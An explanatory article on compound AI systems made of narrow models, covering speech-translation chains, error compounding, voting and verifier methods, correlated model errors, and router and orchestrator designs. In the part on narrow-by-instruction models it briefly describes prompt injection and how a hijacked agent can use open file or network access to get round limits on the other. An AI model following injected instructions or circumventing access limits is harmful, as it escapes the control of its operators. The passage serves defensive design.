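# Systems built from narrow AI models: how they work, when they outperform people, and how they can be overseen

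## What is a system composed of narrow AI models?

A composed system is an AI system in which two or more models each do part of a task and pass results to one another, usually with ordinary software in between. A model is a program that has learned from data to turn inputs into outputs. Engineers often call this kind of system a compound AI system. Each model can be limited to one kind of work, while the whole system does a job that takes a person years to learn. Speech translation is an easy example to picture because it divides into skills that people also practise separately: transcribing speech, translating text and reading aloud.

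### One sentence through three models

Suppose a patient says in English "I can't take aspirin" to a doctor who speaks only Chinese. A speech recogniser turns the recording into English text, a text translator turns that text into Chinese, and a speech synthesiser turns the Chinese text into sound. Koudounas, Futami and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models*, tested many such chains, including one with OpenAI's Whisper as the recogniser, Google's Gemma 3 as the translator and CosyVoice 3 as the synthesiser.

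Suppose the recogniser drops the "t" in "can't" and outputs "I can take aspirin." The translator produces a fluent Chinese sentence with the opposite of the intended meaning, and the synthesiser reads it out clearly. Both did their jobs correctly, but neither had the recording to check against. Engineers call this error propagation. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) points out that information is lost even when the transcript has every word right, because text carries no tone or stress. A worried half-question can therefore come out as a flat statement.

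In return, engineers can train each component on whatever data exists for its own job, and adapt one to a new language without changing the others. So far the comparison has been close. Papi and colleagues compared 12 chains with ten single models, all under 32 billion parameters, and found the chains the most reliable overall, though the newest single models matched or beat them in places. When Koudounas and colleagues played medical clips to native speakers of English and Chinese, the listeners preferred the three-part chain 70% of the time and the best single model 17%, though the test used only 40 clips. The same chain did badly from English into Hindi and Korean, where training data for synthesisers is scarcer, so its weakest component limited the quality of the whole chain.

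The difference between one model and several can also be smaller than it looks. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared single speech models with chains built on the same language model, and reports that one of the single models, Ultravox, behaved almost exactly like its chain. But an explicit chain still has text in the middle that a person or a program can read and correct.

### The words for the parts

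Each model or program inside a composed system is a component. In a handoff, one component passes a result to the next in a required format. In the translator, that format is plain text. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) notes that developers who chain calls to a language model specify which step feeds which and what output format each step must produce.

A narrow model does one kind of task, while a general model can attempt many. Today's general models are mostly large language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, giving chess and ranking search results as examples of narrow tasks. It also classes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, as general-purpose, because researchers can adapt it to related problems such as finding where a drug might bind. That use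 of "general-purpose" is too broad for explaining how limited models combine, so a model that can predict molecular structure but cannot write a letter counts as narrow here.

An agent is a model that works in a loop: it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, contrasts agents with workflows, in which ordinary code fixes the order of the steps in advance. The speech translator is a workflow. An orchestrator is a component that splits up a task, assigns the parts to other components and combines their results. A verifier checks another component's output and accepts or rejects it. It can only check against what it receives, so a verifier that translated the Chinese back into English and compared it with the transcript would catch a translation error but miss the lost "t", because the transcript was already wrong.

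Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. More tokens require more computation, and a composed system often uses far more tokens than one model working alone. A comparison at matched compute gives the system and the single model the same amount of computation.

Two similar-sounding techniques, mixture-of-experts and merging, each produce a single model rather than a system of narrow models. A mixture-of-experts layer sends each token to a few of many sub-networks inside one model, but developers train those sub-networks together, and none does a separate job that a person could name or replace. Merging combines the weights (the learned numbers) of several models into one set, so only one model runs and there are no handoffs.

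### Narrow by training, by instruction or by access

Whisper is narrow because of its training. It turns speech into text and cannot plan a holiday, whatever instructions it is given.

Gemma 3, in the same chain, is a general model instructed only to translate, but it keeps all its other abilities. A general model that developers have told to do only one part of a job is a role-specialised copy, and it stays narrow only as long as it follows that instruction. Attackers can hide a competing instruction in the text the model is processing, which is known as prompt injection.

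Developers can also limit which files, tools and networks a component can reach. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule that security engineers call least privilege to agents, saying that an agent should have only the access its current task needs, that this access should change with the task, and that anything more should need explicit authorisation. One of its examples is OpenAI's Codex programming agents, which run with network access off by default and can edit files only in the active workspace. If a limit on access has no gaps, it holds whatever text the model produces. Anthropic's engineers argue that file access and network access must both be limited, because an attacker who has taken over an agent can use whichever is left open to get round the limit on the other.

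These limits have different effects, and a component can be subject to all of them at once. Training determines what a component is able to do, while access determines what its output can affect, however capable it is. A very strong general model with permission only to read a log file is narrow in its access but not in any other way.

### Three kinds of composed system

Koudounas and colleagues also tested speech chains that use NLLB-200, a model trained only to translate, in place of Gemma 3. Every component in these chains is a specialist, trained separately on different data and able to do only its own task.

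Other systems use one general model in several roles. Anthropic describes a loop in which one call to a language model writes a draft and another criticises it, and a larger system in which a central model divides a programming job among workers. The writer, the critic and the workers can all be the same model given different instructions. Similarly, in MAI-DxO, Microsoft's system for medical diagnosis, a language model plays a panel of doctors.

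In the last kind, a general model calls specialist models. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams that had deployed or piloted agents. Three of the teams paired a general model, which did the reasoning, with specialist models in fields such as chemistry.

Evidence about one kind of system does not apply to another. Separately trained specialists that beat people at a job have learned different things from different data. But copies of one model have all learned the same things, so a copy acting as critic may miss the very mistake that the copy acting as writer made. Some real systems combine kinds. The chain that listeners preferred in the medical clips, for example, put a general model between two specialists.

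### From speech chains to "compound AI"

Engineers were building these systems decades before the current name came into use. *Timbre-Aware LLM-based Direct Speech-to-Speech Translation Extendable to Multiple Language Pairs* (2026) traces the three-part speech chain from JANUS, a 1990s system, through a travel-conversation translator built by the Japanese institute ATR, to the TC-STAR and GALE projects, which took on broadcasts and open-ended topics. From about 2016, researchers also trained single models to turn speech directly into translated text, but these needed large amounts of paired recordings and translations, which are scarce. Outside speech, Eric Drexler proposed in 2019 that advanced AI might take the form of many bounded services.

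In 2023, large language models that could translate, summarise and write code on request turned developers' attention to single models. Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues argued against that focus in a February 2024 post on the Berkeley AI research group's blog. They defined a compound AI system as one that "tackles AI tasks using multiple interacting components", and listed recent results from such systems. AlphaGeometry combined a language model with a conventional symbolic solver and scored between silver and gold medallists on olympiad geometry. At Databricks, a data company where some of them worked, 60% of the applications built on language models retrieved documents first and 30% chained several steps. They also noted that most of the best self-driving cars used several specialised components. They predicted that compound systems would continue to outperform single models even as single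 models improved, but it is still unsettled whether they were right.

Their definition is wider than the one at the start of this section because it includes a single model that software calls 32 times for one exam question. In *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, Chen, Ye and Wang (2025) defined such a system as a large language model with retrievers, tools, agents and orchestrators attached, a definition that would exclude JANUS.

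Composed systems are now common, though nobody has a good count. In a 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues, 59% of deployed agents used more than one model, but only 22 systems answered that question, and the figure excludes systems that run one model in several roles. Half of the 20 teams they interviewed combined models. Some sent easy subtasks to cheaper models or needed a speech component, and one team kept an old model running beside its replacement because the upgrade would have broken the workflow. ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people have used, is also a composed system. Bengio and colleagues describe it as combining several models of different sizes with content processing and web access.

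### What "outperforms people" has to specify

A claim that a system beats people means little unless the system's makers state which people took part, what aids and how much time they had, which cases both sides faced, and how the answers were scored. These details can reverse the result. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested people and 20 models on 960 questions about images. When people saw an image for 80 milliseconds and read the question only afterwards, they got 67% right. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they got 81%. Thirteen of the 20 models beat the first score and six beat the second, though the models and questions were the same.

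The aids people are given affect their scores as much as the time they have. V\*, one of the image tests, asks about small details in large pictures and has a published human score of 99%. People scored 61% under the best conditions that Kang and colleagues offered. The two scores come from somewhat different versions of the test, but much of the gap is probably because Kang and colleagues' participants had a screen of fixed size and could not zoom in. The number of answer choices also affects scores. On a subset of the questions, people's accuracy was 16 to 21 points lower when they chose among the original two to five answers instead of two.

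A claim that machine speech translation matches human translators can be true for one task and false for others. Koudounas and colleagues had listeners compare machine output with human-made tracks. For podcasts translated into English, a two-part chain matched the human version. For podcasts translated out of English, listeners preferred the human version 89% of the time, and in dubbing they preferred it on every clip.

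It is often hardest to find out which people took part. *BetterBench* (2024), a set of criteria for good AI tests, covers whether the human score came from average people or experts, and how the testers obtained it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, also covers the statistical uncertainty of the human score and any important difference between the tests given to people and to the model. Few reports meet these standards. Of 101 reports on image-question tests that Kang and colleagues audited, 52 had no human score, another 28 gave one without the number of people behind it, and only one stated a time limit. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) found similar faults in tests of language understanding and concluded that they did not establish whether models had surpassed people. Models have changed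 enormously since then, but the criticism of the tests' methods still applies.

When a composed system is compared with people, the machine's side needs the same description as the human side, since the result can depend on the tools, the memory and the number of attempts as much as on any model. AlphaCode 2, one of the systems on Zaharia and colleagues' list, matched the 85th percentile of human entrants in programming contests by generating up to a million candidate programs for a problem and filtering them down, which no contestant does. The result is still real, but anyone estimating the cost of using such a system in place of a programmer needs to know how many programs it generates as well as how it ranks.

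## How can limited parts add up to more than a person can do?

Splitting a job into parts creates more places where it can go wrong. Composed systems make up for this mainly by repeating and checking work, which software can do far more easily than people can.

### How small errors compound

Suppose a system gets each step right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the job. Its chance of finishing the job correctly is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of steps, which is about 37% for 100 steps and about one in 23,000 for 1,000 steps.

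Small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of task a model can finish. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate that if a model gets each step right with probability p, the longest task it can finish with success rate s is ln(s) ÷ ln(p) steps. At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps, and raising accuracy to 99.9% extends this to about 690 steps.

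In practice, errors are not so regular. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as words arrived one by one. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first word, but fewer than half its runs were still correct by the fifteenth. When the researchers planted more mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models, including larger ones, made more mistakes of their own. Models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem.

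The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that on longer and more varied work, an agent fails at a constant rate for each minute the task would take a person. The tasks it finishes 80% of the time would then be about a third as long as those it finishes half the time. Ord withdrew the idea in 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that the failure rate can seem to decline even if it stays constant within every task, because agents fail the hard tasks early and the tasks still running are mostly easy. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, calls independent compounding of failures "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It is a reasonable starting point for estimates but doesn't forecast how any particular system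 will perform.

### Voting on every step

A system can reduce errors by repeating a step until one answer leads by three votes. If there are only two possible answers and each vote is independently right with probability p, the system is (p ÷ (1 − p))³ times as likely to accept the right answer as the wrong one. This is because swapping every vote in a run that ends with the right answer three ahead gives a run that ends with the wrong answer three ahead. The original run has three more right votes than wrong ones, so it is more likely by that factor. When p is 99%, the factor is 99³, or 970,299, and the error per step falls from one in a hundred to about one in a million.

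| Lead required | Average votes per step | Error per step | 1,000 steps all correct | 1,000,000 steps all correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no checking) | 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.004% | practically never |
| 2 | 2.04 | 1 in 9,800 | 90% | practically never |
| 3 | 3.06 | 1 in 970,000 | 99.9% | 36% |
| 4 | 4.08 | 1 in 96 million | 99.999% | 99% |

Taking three times as many votes therefore turns a job that almost never succeeds into one that almost always does. But this only works if the right answer is the more likely one. If a model gets a step right 40% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes cuts that to 23%.

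Independence between errors matters just as much. If a model always gets 1% of possible steps wrong and the rest right, its average accuracy is 99%, but every vote on a bad step repeats the same mistake. A task of 100 steps would then succeed 37% of the time, however many votes the system collects. If errors were equally frequent but occurred independently at random, voting would raise that to 99.99%.

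### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system called MAKER on this arithmetic and tested it on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, or about 12 days at one move a second without a break. Cognizant, the company where most of the team work, reports in *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) that reasoning models working alone had failed completely beyond about eight disks, which take 255 moves.

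MAKER calls a language model separately for every move. Each call contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but none of the earlier history. The model returns the next move and the new position, and the software passes both to the next call. All the calls in the full run went to GPT-4.1 mini, a small general model, so MAKER consists of copies of one model, each specialised by its role of making a single move.

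For each move, the software collected answers until one led by three votes. It discarded any response that ran past 750 tokens or broke the required format, which Meyerson and colleagues call red-flagging. The length limit made sense because about one in ten responses over roughly 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand short responses. Discarding malformed responses also reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

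They chose the model and the required lead beforehand, by measuring accuracy on a sample of moves and estimating the price of the full run:

cost ≈ c × s × k ÷ (v × (2p − 1))

Here c is the price of one call, s the number of steps, k the required lead, v the share of responses that remain after red-flagging, and p the accuracy of those responses. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At 99% accuracy, for example, a 95% chance of overall success requires a lead of three for a thousand steps and four for a million. A cheap model can therefore cost less overall than a more accurate one. GPT-4.1 mini was far cheaper than o3-mini, even though o3-mini made fewer errors per move.

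Assigning more moves to each call raises the cost exponentially, because two votes agree only if all their moves match. By the same analysis, calls that each handled 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy would make the whole job more than ten thousand times as expensive.

The system made every move correctly. Most votes ended after three answers, but the vote on one move took 18. Some of the wrong answers in that vote came from reading the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and taking the bottom disk for the top one.

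The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Under the strategy the researchers supplied, each move has exactly one right answer, so software can compare votes by simple matching. Each call needs only the position of the disks and the previous move as input, and the moves are about equally hard. Because the strategy was supplied, the experiment tested whether the system could carry out a plan, not make one. Language models can also write the few lines of ordinary code that solve the puzzle, so Cognizant's claim that no single model can match the result holds only for models without tools.

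A related method has worked on MD5, a procedure that scrambles a message into a short fingerprint, where one wrong bit spoils the result. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a model computing it in a 196-step transcript, while the system repeats each small piece of arithmetic and compares the answers.

Voting did much worse on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of coloured pieces have to swap places. In *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026), OpenAI's o4-mini voted on every move, and a move needed a three-vote lead to be chosen. It solved the puzzle 76% of the time with 11 pieces a side, 16% of the time with 12 and never with 13, which requires only 195 moves. On a few positions the model was wrong more than half the time, usually because it left one piece out of a long row of identical ones.

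Pushkin and Abbé overcame this by making the parts less narrow. When votes on a move disagreed, their system had the model predict eight moves ahead and combined predictions that started from neighbouring positions. This raised the success rate at 13 pieces from zero to 76%, but used nearly five times as many tokens. The smallest parts are not always the best, because a model that handles only one move is less likely to detect an error.

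### Making many attempts and keeping one

A system that can reliably check answers can use a component that is usually wrong, whereas voting needs one that is usually right. If a generator is right 2% of the time, the probability of getting at least one right answer in 200 independent tries is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. AlphaCode 2 relied on the same effect when it generated a million candidate programs.

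Suppose, though, that the verifier passes every right answer and also 1% of the wrong ones. The 200 tries contain on average four right answers and 196 wrong ones, and about two of the wrong ones pass. Only about two thirds of the accepted answers are then right. More tries do not help, because right and wrong answers pile up in the same proportion. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the ceiling as

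τp ÷ (τp + f(1 − p))

where p is the generator's accuracy, τ the share of right answers that the verifier accepts and f the share of wrong ones. To make 99% of accepted answers right, this verifier would have to pass no more than about one wrong answer in 5,000. A better generator also helps: at 20% accuracy, with the original verifier, 96% of accepted answers would be right.

Real tries are less independent than this. Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, solves the average problem in a set of competition mathematics questions 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them, but Iyengar puts the real figure at 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. With up to 10,000 tries, the model produced at least one right answer for 98% of the problems. Taking the most common answer got only about 43% right, so the system often failed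 to pick out a right answer it had produced.

How much a system gains therefore depends heavily on the kind of check. A proof checker examines every step of an argument, and the symbolic solver in AlphaGeometry is similarly rigorous. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) contrasts proof checkers with unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and can miss faults that those inputs don't trigger. This problem is worse with stronger models. Across 17 models, Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs passing a standard set of tests rose from 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, probably because a strong model's wrong programs are nearly right.

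An answer that took many tries also deserves less trust. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) explains that easy problems are solved in the first few attempts, leaving hard ones, where an answer that passes the check is more likely to be wrong. If wrong answers do damage, extra attempts can make the system worse. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics, where experts rechecked accepted solutions and found more errors among those that had needed more attempts.

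Verifiers also reject good work. In Iyengar's data on agents repairing real software, filtering a single attempt cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the agent had no second attempt to fall back on when the filter rejected a correct repair.

### Dividing the work and doing it at once

Copies of one model can vote or make repeated attempts. Specialist models can do the same, and can also combine what they learned from different data. Messages between copies that start with the same material add no information, though each copy may work better when it has less material to process at once.

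Specialists have to be accurate enough to make up for the extra handoffs. Suppose one general model does a whole job correctly 80% of the time. Three specialists in a row, each right 95% of the time with no checks between them, would get the whole job right 86% of the time. At 92% each, they would get it right only 78% of the time, which is worse than the general model. The job also has to split at points where a short handoff carries everything the next component needs. A transcript falls short of that because it leaves out tone of voice.

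Choosing among general models that could all attempt the same question is much harder than dividing work in a speech chain, where each component's job is obvious. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models on a mix of standard exams. The best model scored 92.3%, and a dispatcher that always picked a model with the right answer, whenever there was one, would have scored 96.7%. Chen tried four real dispatchers, and none recovered more than a tenth of the difference. One of them, GPT-5 mini, sent every question to the same model. The wording of a question seems to contain little information about which model will get it right.

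Parallel work saves time only on the parts of a job that don't depend on one another. If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, a hundred workers finish about nine times as fast as one, and no number of workers can be more than ten times as fast. In the Towers of Hanoi, each move depends on the one before, so MAKER could run the votes on a move in parallel but had to make the moves in order. Two hundred attempts at a proof can all run at once. A team of people could do that too, but few employers would pay 200 mathematicians to attempt the same problem separately and then discard nearly all their work.

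### How independent are different models?

Using models from different companies looks like an easy way to get independent errors. Suppose two checkers wrongly accept 10% and 5% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. If the better checker's errors are all shared, the figure is 5% and the second checker adds nothing. Between those limits, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula:

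both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. They tested 15 open models, using small classifiers that read a model's internal activity to judge whether it treats a claim as true. The correlation was 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. In the example, those figures would mean shared errors on 2.9% and 2.2% of false claims, so even the mixed pair would share more than four times as many errors as an independent pair. In the actual tests, mixing families lowered shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it raised them slightly.

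Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they had picked the same option 60% of the time on one set of results, against 33% by chance, and 42% of the time on another, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

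*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates how much independent information a panel of models provides. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry as much information as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. For nine models from seven families, the correlation was 0.39, so the panel carried as much information as 2.2 independent judges. The same measure for human annotators gave 5.8. The panel scored 72% at deciding whether one sentence follows from another, no better than its best single judge, while independent judges of the same quality would have scored about 94%. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable minority opinions.

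In forecasting, too, models' errors are more correlated than people's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models from different companies, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people.

Correlations between pairs of models can still understate how often a whole group fails together. Chen ran 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All of them were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, over twice the share predicted from the pairwise correlations. That estimate rests on only 17 problems, but a system that chooses among its models' answers can never be right when all of them are wrong.

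Mixing different models brings some gain. When Iyengar combined Llama-3-8B with Google's Gemma-7B on mathematics, the share of correct results rose by 1.6 percentage points. If the models' errors had been independent, it would have risen by five. Chen concludes that the gains come from combining models that fail on different questions, not from adding more models. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models largely failed on different moves in Checkers Jumping. They suggest that combining models could help there, but the remedy they tested was having a single model look ahead.

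## How are the parts connected?

The connections in a composed system determine what information each component has when it acts and whether another component can catch its mistakes. The table lists seven common arrangements, and large systems often nest one inside another. When Yubin Kim and colleagues compared five architectures in 2025, which one performed best depended on the task.

| Architecture | What passes between the parts | What chooses the next step | What it suits | What an observer can see |
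|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline | Each component's output, in an agreed format | Code written in advance | Jobs with the same steps every time | Every handoff, in a known order |
| Generator with verifier | A proposed answer one way, a verdict and perhaps criticism the other | The verdict | Problems where checking is easier than solving | Rejected attempts and the stated objections |
| Planner with executor | A plan down, results up | The planner | Long jobs where deciding and doing take different skills | The plan, and whether the actions match it |
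| Router | The whole request, to one model | A small model or classifier | Mixed requests of varying difficulty | Which model answered, often without a reason |
| Orchestrator with workers | Subtasks and selected information down, results up | A central model, as results come in | Open-ended jobs whose steps nobody can list beforehand | Instructions and results, if the operator logs them |
| Panel or debate | Answers and criticisms among several models | A set number of rounds, then a vote or a judge | Judgements where several explanations compete | The whole exchange of arguments |
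| Shared workspace or market | Entries on a common record, or offers and bids | Each component, by reacting or bidding | Work whose order depends on what turns up | Every entry, but no overall plan |

### Pipelines, verifiers and planners

The speech chain is a fixed pipeline. So is MetaGPT, which writes software using copies of a language model that play roles such as product manager and architect and pass work along set channels. *AORCHESTRA* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) criticises fixed workflows as rigid, because they can't add a step when a job turns out to need one. But the rigidity makes faults easier to find, because an engineer can check the same sequence of handoffs for every job.

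Adding a verifier turns the line into a loop. *ODSA* (Meng and Zhang, 2026) describes a system in which one language model performs every role. The verifier sees only the problem and a proposed answer, and is instructed to assume the answer is wrong and look for a counterexample. If it finds no fault, the system returns the answer. Otherwise, the verifier adds its own solution to the candidates and the work continues. A verifier that always objected would keep the loop running forever, so the system accepts the fifth proposal without checking it.

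Simply asking a model to criticise and revise its own answer can make the answer worse. One round of this lowered accuracy in five of the six combinations of model and test that Meng and Zhang tried. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on programming problems, for example, fell from 87% to 79%. ODSA raised accuracy in all six combinations, but cost between 9 and 22 times as much per problem as a single answer.

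A simpler method did nearly as well as ODSA for the same money. It generates several answers independently and gives them all to one more model call, which writes the final answer. Meng and Zhang compared the two methods on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from experts in many fields. The methods tied at 60.7% with Gemma 4 31B, the simpler one scored 2.7 points higher with GPT-OSS-120B, and ODSA scored 6 points higher with DeepSeek V4 Flash. These differences are small for a sample of only 50 problems.

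Some systems have a planner that decides what to do and an executor that does it. In Cicero, which Meta built to play the negotiation game Diplomacy, a planning component chose the moves and a language model wrote messages to suit them. Different models can be good at the two jobs. Sakana AI is a Japanese company that sells systems built on other companies' models. Its *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) notes that some models propose good plans but are less reliable at editing files and operating tools.

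### Choosing one model for each request

A router saves money by sending easy requests to cheap models, and can raise quality by matching requests to models' strengths. The router in *Uno-Orchestra* (2026) chooses among nine models from four companies, and the models' prices per token differ more than a hundredfold. It also picks an operation from a fixed list, such as checking a fact or running a command. Such choices can be logged and counted.

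Fugu, the faster of the two systems in Sakana AI's report, makes choices that are harder to interpret. A language model reads the request, and a small added layer turns its internal activity into a score for each available model. Fugu uses these scores to choose which model receives the request. Because this routing step produces no text, it adds little delay but leaves no stated reason for the choice.

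Sakana AI trained this router in two stages. In the first, every model in the pool answered each training question several times, and the router learned to give higher scores to the models that were right more often. In the second, the engineers ran many slightly altered versions of the router on whole programming jobs, blended the most successful ones and repeated the process.

On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, Fugu scored 92.9%, against 88.5% for the best model in its pool. But on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents work on real software projects, it scored 59.0%, against 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, even though it could have sent every request to Opus. Part of that gap may come from the test conditions, because Sakana AI ran Fugu with a minimal set of tools and used the scores reported by the other models' developers.

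The dispatchers that Chen tested gained little on single exam questions. Fugu has an advantage on long jobs because it can choose a model again at every turn. On Terminal Bench, a test of command-line work, it switched between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, using Opus at critical points in debugging. It scored 80.2%, two percentage points above GPT-5.5 alone.

### ToolOrchestra: a small model that directs larger ones

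Unlike a router, an orchestrator uses each result to decide what to do next. Su, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia and the University of Hong Kong trained Orchestrator-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, to do this (*ToolOrchestra*, 2025).

The model works in a loop of up to 50 turns. In each turn, it reads the task and the record so far, reasons in writing about what to do, and calls one tool. Software then runs the tool and adds the result to the record. The tools include web search, search of a local document collection, and a program that runs Python code. They also include narrow models for mathematics and programming, and larger general models such as GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B.

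Every tool has a name, a description and a list of inputs, so the orchestrator calls GPT-5 the same way it calls a search engine. To describe a model, the researchers ran it on ten sample tasks and had another language model summarise how it did. Qwen3-32B, for instance, is described as strong in biology but weak on exact chemical names.

Su and colleagues first tried prompting alone, without training. They gave GPT-5 and the small Qwen3-8B 300 questions and a choice of four models to call, with instructions to get the best results at the lowest cost. Qwen3-8B called GPT-5, the strongest of the four, 73% of the time. GPT-5 called either itself or its smaller relative GPT-5-mini 98% of the time.

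The researchers concluded that untrained orchestrators favour related models or the strongest model, regardless of price. Only GPT-5's results support the claim about related models. In the main experiment, GPT-5 called GPT-5-mini about twice as often as GPT-5. A preference for the strongest model can't explain this, but the instruction to save money might.

#### How the training works

For each training task, the orchestrator makes a group of attempts. An attempt that fails to solve the task earns nothing, however cheap it was. A successful attempt earns

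reward = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

Each m measures whether the attempt was correct, how little it cost, how fast it was, or how often it used a particular tool. The software rescales each measure within the group so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The weights w, between 0 and 1, represent what the user wants. In one example, an employee with confidential files asks the system to avoid outside services, so the weights are 1 for local search and for two models the company can run on its own machines, and 0 for everything else.

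The method, group relative policy optimisation, then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the user cares equally about correctness and cost, and there are three attempts. One solves the task for 5 cents, another solves it for 25 cents, and the last spends 5 cents and fails. Their rewards are 2, 1 and 0, so the average is 1. Training makes the choices in the 5-cent success more likely and those in the failure less likely. The 25-cent success has no effect because its reward equals the average. If every attempt in a group succeeds, only cost, speed and the user's preferences separate them.

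The researchers also varied the available tools and their prices from task to task, so that the orchestrator would learn to use the tools' descriptions instead of memorising one set of tools. The training material included about 4,000 artificial tasks in ten fields, including finance, medicine and travel. A language model wrote each task along with a correct sequence of actions, which software could use to check the orchestrator's attempts.

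#### What training added

Su and colleagues tested the orchestrator on three benchmarks: text-only questions from Humanity's Last Exam; FRAMES, whose questions need facts from several Wikipedia articles; and τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service. The costs and times below are averages over the first two.

| System | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
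| Qwen3-8B with basic tools | 4.7% | 26.5% | 40.7% | 1.3 cents | 2.2 min |
| Qwen3-8B directing other models, untrained | 30.6% | 68.9% | 72.3% | 27.6 cents | 18.3 min |
| Orchestrator-8B (Qwen3-8B after training) | 37.1% | 76.3% | 80.2% | 9.2 cents | 8.2 min |
| GPT-5 with basic tools | 35.1% | 74.0% | 77.7% | 30.2 cents | 19.8 min |
| GPT-5 directing other models, untrained | 21.2% | 57.5% | 62.3% | 17.8 cents | 13.6 min |

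Most of the small model's gain in accuracy came from calling stronger models. Training then added 6.5 points on Humanity's Last Exam and cut the cost by two thirds. GPT-5 did worse with the extra models than without them, which Su and colleagues attribute to its tendency to delegate to GPT-5-mini.

The lead over GPT-5 is less certain than the saving. Su and colleagues could get only 77.7% with GPT-5 on τ²-Bench, but OpenAI had reported 84.2%, which is higher than the orchestrator's score. The orchestrator's performance also depends on the models it directs. With a set of models it had not used in training, which did not include GPT-5, it scored 22.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, though this was still the best result of any orchestrator tested with that set.

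ToolOrchestra's trained orchestrator made about eight calls per task. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini received 3.3 of them, and the narrow mathematics and programming models received only 0.3. The results are therefore evidence that a small general model can learn to direct larger general models and search tools, but they provide little evidence about combining narrow specialists.

### Orchestrators in 2026

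Newer orchestrators do more than choose which tool to call. In Ruan and colleagues' system, AOrchestra, the orchestrator creates a new worker for each subtask by specifying its instruction, the information it may read, the tools it may use and the model that runs it. A worker can therefore be narrow both in what it is told to do and in what it can access. The orchestrator can only delegate a subtask or finish the job, and never touches files or websites itself. Each worker returns a short summary, any files it produced and a log of errors, so anyone who wants to know how it reached its result has to read the worker's own record.

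The benefit varied greatly with the model. Ruan and colleagues report that AOrchestra with Gemini 3 Flash scored 82% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repair, while the best of the other agent designs scored 64%. With DeepSeek V3.2, AOrchestra scored 76% and a very simple agent scored 84%. The gain with Gemini nearly vanished when each system had three attempts at every problem, with scores of 86% and 85%. On GAIA, a set of research questions that require tools, AOrchestra still led by 13 points after three attempts.

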